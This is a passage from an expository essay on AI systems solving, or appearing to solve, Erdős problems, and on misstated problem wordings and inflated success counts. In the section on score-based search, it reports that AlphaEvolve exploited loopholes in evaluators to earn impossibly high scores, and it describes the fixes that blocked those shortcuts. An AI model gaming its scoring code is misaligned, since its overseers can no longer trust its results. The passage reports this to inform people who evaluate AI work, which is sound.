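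Bloom answered the same day. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question it settled in at least one source. He judged the question to be about as hard as a mathematical competition problem, a kind AI systems were already good at solving. He thought it might even have appeared in a competition, in which case the solution could have been in the training data. The harder 1996 version apparently remained open. The problem had been listed as open for nearly 30 years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously worked on it. He had copied it to the site without doing so himself.

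Bloom was less sure what Erdős had intended in 1997. One possibility is that Erdős knew the easy solution, was thinking of the harder problem, and miswrote it twice. Bloom called this pure speculation, and noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which its four authors would probably have remarked on if they had known it. The omission is weak evidence that they had overlooked it, in which case Erdős may have meant the 1997 question as written and misjudged its difficulty. A list of problems doesn't distinguish a question like that from one he miswrote.

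Nobody in the discussion disputed that a listed problem had been solved. Before the checks were complete, Buzzard had said that solving even a neglected Erdős problem would be a bigger deal than solving a random question from an obscure paper. Alexeev conceded that the result deserved an "asterisk", since Erdős had probably intended a different formulation, but he objected to calling the proof "Olympiad-level". He preferred to say that it came from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume containing the most beautiful proof of every theorem. I think the proof's simplicity settles less than either side supposed, because a short proof is evidence that few people had looked at the problem, but it is also what mathematicians hope to find.

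Bloom has since changed the statement on the site, and the harder form was apparently still open when Alexeev wrote in December 2025. Joseph Myers, another participant in the discussion, concluded from the episode that problems don't divide cleanly into solved and unsolved. A problem can be unsolved because it is hard, because nobody has spent time on it, or because its literal version is much easier than what its author had in mind.

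Alexeev sorts the faulty statements he encountered into three kinds. Some contain slips in the Lean text, as in Problem 480, where the formal version required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Others lack a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. Problem 56 has a genuine counterexample from 1994 with a parameter of 212, but when Alexeev tried to formalize it, Aristotle found a worthless one with parameters as small as 2. He suggests Problem 124 is of a third kind, where the formal text is accurate but the human mathematician missed something. He thinks finding faults of this kind may be the most useful, because it directs attention to the details that make a problem hard.

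Harmonic made no such distinctions in its publicity. The mathematician John Baez quoted the company's claim, on its news page, that Aristotle had solved several open Erdős problems "which had been unsolved for decades". He discussed three problems and noted that Aristotle had only exploited the error in the formal text for one of them, Problem 480.

### Problem 728: a gap between factorials

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

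If a!b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n only slightly, which follows from counting factors of 2. The number of factors of 2 in m! is m minus the number of 1s in the binary form of m; for instance, 4! = 24 has three factors of 2, and 4 is 100 in binary. Since a!b! can't have more factors of 2 than n! does, a + b − n is at most the total number of 1s in the binary forms of a and b. Neither a nor b is larger than n, so that total is at most about 2 log₂ n.

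Problem 728 weakens the requirement. It asks for a!b! to divide n!(a + b − n)!, and the extra factorial supplies about as many 2s as were missing. Can the gap a + b − n now be larger? As Bloom's site displayed it, the problem took a small ε > 0 and a constant C > 0 and asked for whole numbers with

a > εn, b > εn, a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and a + b > n + C log n.

If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so both products equal n!b! and one divides the other. If b = n as well, the gap is n, which is larger than C log n for every large n. For example, a = b = n = 100 works for any C up to 21. This solution is trivial in the same way as a = n, b = 1 in the small example about factors, and we learn nothing about factorials from it.

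Participants in the site's forum settled on a version that requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n and allows C to be arbitrarily large. The upper bound excludes a = n but keeps examples such as n = 6, a = 5, b = 3, where 5!3! = 720 divides 6!2! = 1440. If a small C were enough, the question would have been answered more than half a century ago. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) cites published solutions to a 1968 problem of Erdős that give, for a sufficiently small C, values of a and b close to n/2 for which a!b! divides n! alone.

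Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* repairs the formal statement differently, by keeping the gap between C log n and C′ log n for a second constant C′. For large n this also excludes a = n, because b would have to be both larger than εn and smaller than C′ log n. But the statement requires only one example, so trivial examples with small n are still possible. With C = 10 and C′ = 11, n = a = 10 and b = 24 satisfy every condition, since 10 log 10 is about 23.03 and 11 log 10 about 25.33. Such examples don't exist for every pair of constants, so they don't prove the formal theorem. The result that Sothanaphan writes up avoids this problem because it requires infinitely many examples and includes the upper bound on a and b.

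### Three days in January

Barreto and his friend Liam Price had been giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They found that the model made little progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof of Problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean. According to Sothanaphan, the site's statement of the problem was vague at that point. The proof settled one reading, and the forum's consensus was to count it as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version the participants had identified as the real problem. The model answered yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports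 that the informal argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle repaired without help.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. The requirement then becomes a statement about binomial coefficients, the numbers of ways to choose some objects from a larger set: the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k must divide the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. It is enough to check this for one prime p at a time:

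1. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times p divides the second binomial coefficient equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 5 and p = 2 the sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and the coefficient, 252, is divisible by 4 but not by 8.
2. The number of times p divides the first coefficient is at most the highest power of p found in any single one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. So m needs many carries, and none of the k numbers after it may be divisible by an unusually high power of p.
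3. If p is larger than 2k, this is automatic. When p<sup>J</sup> divides m + i for some i up to k, the last J digits of m in base p are all larger than p/2, and each of them forces a carry.
4. For smaller primes, consider all m between M and 2M, where M is large and k is about C log M. In each base at least a third of the digits of a typical m force a carry. The proof shows that values of m with too few carries, or followed by too high a power of p, are rare. They are so rare that even after adding up the exceptions for all primes up to 2k, some m remains that works for every prime at once.

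Because C can be any constant in step 4, this settles the version agreed on the forum. Tao observed that the same argument works for much larger gaps, up to about exp(c√log n) for a small constant c.

The forum participant KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, then searched the literature and found none for this one. Tao called the result a milestone. He judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, and in the spirit of the question as the site's community had reconstructed it. He added that the solution used existing methods and that similar results were already known.

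The closeness of those results became clear within a week. Forum participants wrote to Pomerance, who had studied divisors of the same binomial coefficients in a 2015 paper. He replied on 11 January that modifying his own argument should give a similar theorem, and soon wrote a note proving it. One lemma he proposed was identical to one in the AI proof. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the AI proof closely follows earlier human arguments.

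### How long had the problem been open?

Problem 728 had been open for half a century, counting from the 1975 paper, but the wording on the site had a one-line solution, so nobody who tried that version can have been stumped by it. The version that Aristotle proved is much more recent. Sothanaphan dates the forum's agreement on it to 4 or 5 January, a day or two before the proof, whereas Tao wrote that the reconstruction dated from "the last few months". Both could be right if participants had noticed the trivial solutions earlier and only agreed in January on how large C should be. Either way, the failure to find an earlier solution is weak evidence of difficulty, as Tao pointed out, because people seldom publish answers to a question that nobody has stated properly. Pomerance's quick reply suggests that the right expert could have solved it soon after being asked.

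Problem 124 also doesn't support a claim that AI succeeded where decades of human effort had failed, but for a different reason. The wording that Aristotle proved had been in print since 1997, so "open for decades" was literally true of it. But Bloom knew of nobody who had seriously tried it, and the proof did not settle the harder question from 1996. The Decoder reports Tao's general warning that many of the easier Erdős problems have never received serious study, so a problem's age doesn't measure how much effort people have put into it.

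But a repaired problem's age is a poor reason to discount the solver's work when the solver's first answer prompted the repair. According to Sothanaphan, the forum discussed what Problem 728 should mean because Barreto had posted a proof of one reading of it. Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 likewise made it obvious that the difficulty lies in removing the 1s, a fact the 1997 wording had hidden. People repaired both problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro worked on the agreed version of Problem 728 only after Barreto gave it to the model. But without an answer to object to, people might have left the old wordings unchanged for years.

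When a question is repaired after someone has attempted an answer, the new wording may drift towards what the method can already prove. This doesn't seem to have happened with Problem 728. Forum participants rejected the first proof as incomplete and asked for more, and the method turned out to work for gaps far larger than the agreed version required. AI systems also solved Problems 729 and 401 on 10 and 11 January, and modified forms of the same argument solve both.

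## How often correct answers miss the question: counts from 2025 and 2026

Problems 124 and 728 became known because an AI system had answered them, so they are poor evidence of how common such cases are. A better estimate requires running one system on a whole list of problems and publishing the bad answers along with the good ones, as Google DeepMind did in December 2025.

### Seven hundred problems in a week

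From 2 to 9 December, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers as ordinary mathematical prose. Part of the agent is a checker, also working in prose, that filters out answers it judges to be wrong, and it let 212 through. A team of mathematicians, most of them outside their own speciality, cut these down to 27 for specialists to examine. The final verdicts on the 212 were:

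| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading nobody intended | 50 |
| Correct and as intended | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Only 27 answers reached the specialists, but 63 were correct, so the initial graders must have set aside at least 36 correct ones, presumably because they noticed that these relied on a wrong reading of the problem.

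About two thirds of the 200 graded answers were wrong, even though Aletheia's own checker had passed them. Of the 63 correct ones, 50 did not answer the intended question, partly because the prompt left out the conventions of Bloom's site.

### The thirteen

Eight of the 13 remaining answers were already in the literature. In five cases, Aletheia found the published solution and cited it. In the other three (Problems 397, 659 and 1089), it produced a solution that people later found in print. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

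Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied these three solutions, but they could not rule out that the underlying model had learned the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

That leaves five apparently new solutions. Three of them (654, 935 and 1040) each settle only one part of a multi-part problem. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team thought most highly of the solution to Problem 1051, which they tentatively called slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. Their experts thought none of the five would make a paper by itself, though people and AI systems together later extended the solution to 1051 into a research paper.

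The team at one point counted nine new solutions, and its total was substantially higher than 13. These counts fell to five and 13 as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, which took longer than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues therefore regard their count of new solutions as an upper bound.

### Problem 75: a hard proof of the wrong statement

An appendix to the study describes an answer about graphs that the team nearly counted. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some pairs of which are joined by edges. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. If a graph is infinite, its chromatic number can be infinite. The smallest infinite size, that of the set of whole numbers, is ℵ₀, and the next two are ℵ₁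 and ℵ₂.

As listed, Problem 75 asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite pieces all contain very large independent sets. For every ε > 0, any piece with n vertices must have an independent set of more than n<sup>1−ε</sup> vertices once n is large enough. Aletheia's proof is short:

1. By a 2020 theorem of Chris Lambie-Hanson, there are graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite pieces need many colours only if they are enormous. Aletheia chose one in which a piece that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least 2<sup>2<sup>k−3</sup></sup> vertices.
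2. A piece with n vertices therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours.
3. Some colour covers at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) of those vertices. They form an independent set, and for large n this is more than n<sup>1−ε</sup>.

The proof is correct, and Bloom had copied the problem accurately from an article Erdős published in 1995. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős's wording had left out a condition, that the graph have only ℵ₁ vertices. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in another 1995 article.

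A second proof shows more clearly what the missing condition excludes. Erdős had also asked for independent sets that contain a fixed proportion of the n vertices, and another Google DeepMind model answered that version. The graph's vertices are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from a large ordered set, and its edges join (x, y) to (y, z). Given any n of these pairs, a coin toss for each element decides whether it goes into a set A. The pairs among the n with x in A and y outside it form an independent set, because an element shared by two joined pairs would have to be both in A and outside it. Each pair has probability 1/4 of being in this independent set, so some choice of A gives one with at least n/4 pairs. But to make the chromatic number ℵ₁, the proof uses an ordered set of size 2<sup>ℵ₁</sup>, which is larger than ℵ₁, so the graph has too many vertices for the intended question.

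The 1982 paper contains essentially the same argument, and the team could not tell from the logs whether the model had derived the argument independently or reproduced it from its training data.

The proof of Problem 124 was so easy that it suggested something might be wrong with the statement. A reviewer who looked only for suspiciously easy answers would have missed the error in Problem 75, because the wrong statement was itself a reasonable research question.

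### Where formal statements go wrong

Aletheia's answers involved no Lean, so they carry no information about errors in translating English into Lean. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have counted those. Their collection had grown to 7,559 Lean statements by late 2026, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, and they had fixed 291 misformalizations. They sort them by where the error enters:

| Level | What went wrong | Fixed | Share |
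|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source is accurate and explicit, but the Lean text departs from it | 252 | 87% |
| Underspecified | The source is accurate but leaves something for the reader to supply | 23 | 8% |
| Source | The source itself does not express what its author intended | 16 | 5% |

A definition of polynomials with odd coefficients was mistranslated into Lean. The first version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. In Lean, every polynomial has zero coefficients above its degree, and zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The corrected version requires odd coefficients only up to the degree.

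The Oxford mathematician Ben Green included this question in a list: if A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N<sup>0.49</sup> members, must some member of A plus some member of B be composite? He did not state that N must be large, which any number theorist would assume, and the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1 and A = B = {1}, the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the formal statement is false.

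Erdős introduced an error into Problem 918 when he repeated it in 1969. The problem, as he and Hajnal posed it in 1968, was to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. In 1969 he left out "at most", so the chromatic number of each subgraph had to be exactly ℵ₀. No such graph exists, because if ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them. Those vertices have no edges between them, so the subgraph they form has chromatic number 1. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind theorem prover, and commenters on Bloom's site each found trivial solutions of this sort, which alerted the maintainers to the error.

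The table counts only errors that somebody has found and fixed, so the small share of source errors does not mean that sources are reliable. Anyone who knows Lean can find a translation error by comparing the Lean statement with its source, but a source error may stay hidden until somebody produces a strange proof or an expert objects. The maintainers rank source errors as the hardest for a Lean expert to fix.

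An audit of a random sample gives a better estimate of how many errors remain. The maintainers checked all 100 statements in a fixed test set and found 14 unfaithful ones, a number they treat as a minimum. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard as the originals, and four could not be proved. Only three of the 14 were weaker than intended and so could give a solver unearned credit.

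But the sample contained no open conjectures. Half of it was research results that people had already proved, and the rest was textbook facts and routine tests. Open conjectures could well be misstated more often, since writing a proof is one of the main ways to discover that a statement is wrong. Machine-written statements are a further risk. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 integer-sequence conjectures translated into Lean by software, acknowledges that some of its statements are probably misformalized but gives no rate.

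### The repairs to Problem 978

Problem 978 concerns whether a polynomial f of degree k, with whole-number coefficients and no factorization, has infinitely many (k−2)-power-free values. The statement also needs a condition that excludes any f whose values are all divisible by p<sup>k−2</sup> for some prime p. The problem shows that the right condition can be hard to find even when everybody knows one is missing.

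Erdős (1953) states in the opening lines of *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* that the coefficients of f have no common factor and that the leading coefficient is positive. Anyone who copies only the question leaves out these conventions.

The first of them is that if the coefficients of f have no common factor, any number that divides every value of f must also divide k!. As in Problem 728, the number of factors of 2 in k! is k minus the number of 1s in the binary form of k. So 2<sup>k−1</sup> can divide every value only if k is a power of two. This explains an exception to Erdős's theorem on (k−1)-power-free values, and the later question about k−2 includes the same exception.

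Successive versions closed one hole at a time:

1. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, the Lean file for the problem, required k > 2 and that no p<sup>k−1</sup> divide every value. The cubic x³ + 2 is enough to answer that version. With k = 3, a value is (k−2)-power-free only if no prime divides it at all, so it must be 1 or −1, and x³ + 2 takes such a value only at x = −1.
2. By May Google DeepMind required k > 3, ruled out powers of two and added the positive leading coefficient. The condition on primes still used k − 1 where the question uses k − 2. Take x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) + 8, which does not factor. A product of five consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 120, so every value is a multiple of 8 and none is cube-free. The polynomial still meets the condition, because its value at x = 0 is 8, which no fourth power of a prime divides.
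3. The amended English wording in *Formal Conjectures* uses the right exponent. For every prime p there must be some n for which p<sup>k−2</sup> does not divide f(n).

That wording also still excludes degrees that are powers of two, although the condition on primes has made this unnecessary. A January 2026 copy of Bloom's page, on primereboot.pages.dev, follows the general question with the special case of whether n⁴ + 2 is squarefree infinitely often. This polynomial has degree 4, so the amended question no longer covers it, and the Lean file lists it separately. The editors made the statement safe by excluding some cases that were never a problem, like the student in Lakatos's dialogue who retreated to convex polyhedra.

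### When the statement is a score

Many problems ask for the best example of something, such as the tightest packing of a set of shapes. A program that searches for one needs a score to improve, and the code that computes the score serves as the problem's statement. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, most of which they could put in this form. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, an evaluator supplied by the user runs and scores the results, and those that score well go into the next round. By the count in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result for 23 problems, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

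It was also very good at finding loopholes in the evaluators, according to a blog post by Tao, one of the paper's four authors, copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. One weakness the paper mentions is code that tests a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the code checks only whole numbers, x(x − 1) passes, although it equals −1/4 at x = 1/2.

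The first problem the team tried went wrong in a similar way. The goal was to find a non-negative function f, with total integral 1, that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest value of ∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx over all shifts t between 0 and 1, which mathematicians had proved can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, so it got impossibly high scores.

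The researchers would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked well on the related problems. For these functions, the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width. The minimum can therefore be found with a finite number of exact calculations, which leaves AlphaEvolve no estimate to exploit.

On two geometric problems they changed the score or the checks to block shortcuts:

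- Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To look for a counterexample, a program has to make distances nearly equal. It can cheat by bunching the vertices, for instance four near each corner of a triangle, because every vertex then has four others at almost the same distance. The authors fixed the polygon's diameter at 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that bunching made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.
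- Another problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit rounding errors, so the authors required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100. AlphaEvolve still found an arrangement of seven that was accurate to within rounding. Other researchers had already proved that one exists.

A Lean proof of a faulty statement still proves something, but a high score may not answer any mathematical question, because it can depend on rounding. One of Georgiev and colleagues' new results is an arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions. They needed a separate mathematical argument to turn an almost perfect arrangement into an exact one. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later paper that uses AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that reflect the intended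 mathematics among the jobs left to the mathematician.

### What the percentages depend on

Aletheia's 13 successes out of 700 problems give a rate of 1.9%, but this is not the rate at which it solved open problems, because eight of the 13 were not open, although the database listed them as such. The figure may also leave out some correct answers, since Aletheia's checker held back the answers to 488 problems.

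Other lists have the same trouble with labels. *Formal Conjectures* set aside 100 open conjectures as a test, and its maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, three of them because the answer was already in print. Nearly half of the conjectures in *OEIS Open* concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries have no links or references, and the paper suggests that most of them have received little attention.

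Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to Scientific American, it records about 100 problems that AI tools have helped move to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. The Decoder reports one of his caveats on the wiki, that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A simple count therefore gives an exercise the same weight as a serious theorem.

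A tally of successes also can't give a success rate, since people rarely announce failed attempts. Feng and colleagues complain that the case for AI "accelerating science" usually rests on the successes alone, leaving out the hours people spend checking wrong proofs and looking for earlier sources. They reported their own failures prominently on Tao's advice. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its senior authors, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) want evaluations to consider the exact statement attempted, the resources used and the human help given.

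The number of answers that miss the question depends most on who decides what the question was. Experts decided this for Aletheia's answers, and they had to leave 12 ungraded. Their judgement is hard to separate from the problem's difficulty, because an easy solution is a reason to suspect that Erdős meant something else. If he sometimes asked an easy question by mistake, as he may have done with Problem 124, a grader who reasons this way will count a faithful answer as a misreading. Problem 75 is an example of the opposite error, in which a hard solution makes a faulty statement look sound.

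Success rates from different studies aren't comparable either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites a run in which a formal proof agent resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%. That agent had to prove everything in Lean, whereas Aletheia could succeed by citing a paper. Both figures are also out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which *FrontierMath Erdős* records as solving many of its 68 problems at once.

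## Problems solved as their authors meant them, April to September 2026

In April and May 2026, AI models settled two Erdős problems whose wording nobody disputed, so mathematicians could consider how much each result mattered, based on how hard people had tried before and whether the method worked on other problems. In September, Bloom and the research group Epoch AI published a test on 68 problems that Bloom had chosen beforehand for their interest.

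### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set A, other than {1}, by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. In 1935 he proved that this sum stays below a fixed bound for every primitive set. He later conjectured that the primes give the largest value, about 1.637, and Jared Lichtman proved this in his doctoral thesis in 2022.

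Problem 1196 is a 1966 conjecture of Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. No bound below 1 would work, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose sum approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman had lowered the bound to about 1.399 but could not lower it further.

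Liam Price, who had worked with Barreto on Problem 728, knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, and said it took an expert to understand it. He and Tao then shortened the proof.

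Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, set out the method. It uses chains of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 3, 6, 12. A primitive set contains at most one number from any such chain. If one picks a chain at random, the probabilities that it passes through the various members of A therefore add up to at most 1. To solve the problem, it is enough to find a random chain that passes through each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a):

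1. Split log n according to the prime factors of n. For example, log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.
2. Use this as a rule for stepping down from n: divide by a power of the prime p with probability (log p)/(log n), for each power that divides n. From 12 one can divide by 2 or by 4, each with probability about 0.28, or by 3, with probability about 0.44. By step 1 the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Reverse the process to get a random chain that starts at 1 and climbs forever. It passes through a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n).
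4. The probabilities for the members of A add up to at most 1, so Erdős's sum is at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x.

The exact formula behind step 3 came after the model's proof, from Barreto and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin, working independently.

Number theorists have long known the identity in step 1, but none of them had used it on this problem. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He explained in a forum comment, quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*, that they began by transferring the problem to a continuous setting, whereas the model kept to whole numbers.

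A comparison by Alexeev and colleagues shows that a different chain gives a weaker limit. Erdős's 1935 argument amounts to always removing the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. This gives a limit of about 1.781 instead of 1. It can't give a better one, because it uses only part of the assumption that A is primitive, and sets that satisfy just that part can come arbitrarily close to 1.781. Tao concluded that the problem may have been easier than people expected.

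### What the method gave

The method also works on problems that Price had not asked about. In a similar run, GPT-5.4 Pro proved Problem 1217, another 1966 conjecture by the same three mathematicians, which concerns long divisibility chains inside a given set. With more human input, Alexeev and colleagues used the method to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes and to prove a conjecture of William Banks and Greg Martin that specialists had long regarded as a master theorem for the subject. The conjecture was false as first stated because it allowed the prime 2. Alexeev and colleagues proved the version for odd primes, which Lichtman had proposed.

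Others extended this work. Przemek Chojecki, also working with GPT-5.4, answered Problem 858, which concerns a related kind of set. Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that similar results hold for polynomials and permutations. But the method doesn't seem to help with Problem 143, which replaces whole numbers with real numbers that must stay some distance from one another's multiples. Real numbers have no comparable divisibility structure from which to build the chains.

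I think Problem 1196 stands out because specialists had tried and failed to solve it, and because the model's method then proved a conjecture they already considered central. Neither elegance nor reuse alone sets it apart. Lichtman called the argument a "Book Proof", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), but Alexeev had used the same image for the proof of Problem 124. The argument for Problem 728 was also reused, to settle Problems 729 and 401. Most applications of the Problem 1196 method so far are still about primitive sets or close relatives of them. Tao told Scientific American that the long-term significance was not yet clear.

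### The unit distance problem

If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? With unit spacing, points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

In 1946 Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 6n such pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns them into unit distances. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways. By choosing among them well, Erdős obtained n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup> pairs for a constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, so this count grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large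 enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n<sup>4/3</sup>.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company had not built the model specifically for mathematics and had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs.

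The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture clearly answered the question he meant to ask. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplify the argument and comment on it individually. Bloom notes that by 1995 Erdős was offering $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

The construction generalizes the grid. In complex numbers, the points of a square grid are the Gaussian integers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and the fraction (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1. Adding that fraction to a point moves it by exactly 1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, known as number fields:

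1. Choose a number field in which each number has f complex coordinates. Its integers, together with fractions whose denominator is a certain fixed number, form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions.
2. Find many numbers u in this grid whose f coordinates all have absolute value 1. They take the place of (3 + 4i)/5.
3. Keep the grid points in a bounded region. Adding any u to a point well inside the region gives another point of the region.
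4. Plot only one coordinate of each point. This puts all the points on a plane, no two of them coincide, and every step u now has length 1.

As f increases, the number of points and the number of available steps both grow exponentially. If the number of steps grows fast enough, each point has about n<sup>δ</sup> others at distance 1, which is what the disproof needs. But the grid also becomes sparser in larger fields, which could cancel the gain. A construction by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, well known to number theorists, gives an infinite sequence of fields in which the sparseness is limited enough for the growth in steps to outweigh it.

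Erdős had kept the number field fixed and used more and more primes to find his distances, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and let the field grow. Sawin explains in the *Remarks* that this was hard to find step by step because any single field, however large, gives Erdős's old bound again. Someone who tried a few larger fields would see no sign that they helped. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the commentators, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had considered letting the size grow but found the prospect "very scary", because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

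The gain was tiny at first, with δ about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup> in the simplified proof. Within days, Sawin (2026) raised δ to 0.014 by sharpening every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. The 1984 limit allows δ to be at most 1/3.

### How specialists judged the disproof

Gowers wrote in the *Remarks* that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close to that. But he had first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things.

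Gowers made this more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct an argument. For the disproof the list seems short: look for a counterexample, generalize the known construction, and try a sequence of fields of growing size, keeping the primes small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, about how many different distances n points must determine, would need a much longer list, though he called this wild speculation. The first hint is also more helpful than it looks, because Gowers had thought about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it.

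Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, believed that the experts who checked the proof could have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. But before the model's proof, they had no particular reason to come together and look.

Bloom asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". The result showed that deep number theory is more useful for such questions than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools like those a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. The answer and the method differ in value, since the answer surprised nearly everyone, while the method combined known theory in a way nobody had carried through.

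Four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, soon used techniques related to those in the disproof to find sets of real numbers for which Erdős's sum-product conjecture fails. Roughly, the conjecture is that if you form all the sums and all the products of pairs from a finite set of numbers, at least one of the two collections must be nearly as large as possible. Quanta Magazine reported in August that the version for whole numbers remained open. In Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Bloom says the earlier result helped because you try a bit harder once you know something might be possible. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the technique to Guth and Katz's problem or to unit distances in three dimensions.

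### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Both successes came from giving problems to models and publishing what worked. Tao, discussing Problem 1196, and Wood, discussing the unit distance result, repeated the familiar warning that failed attempts go unreported. Smithsonian magazine quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, complaining that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its prompts, training data or computing costs.

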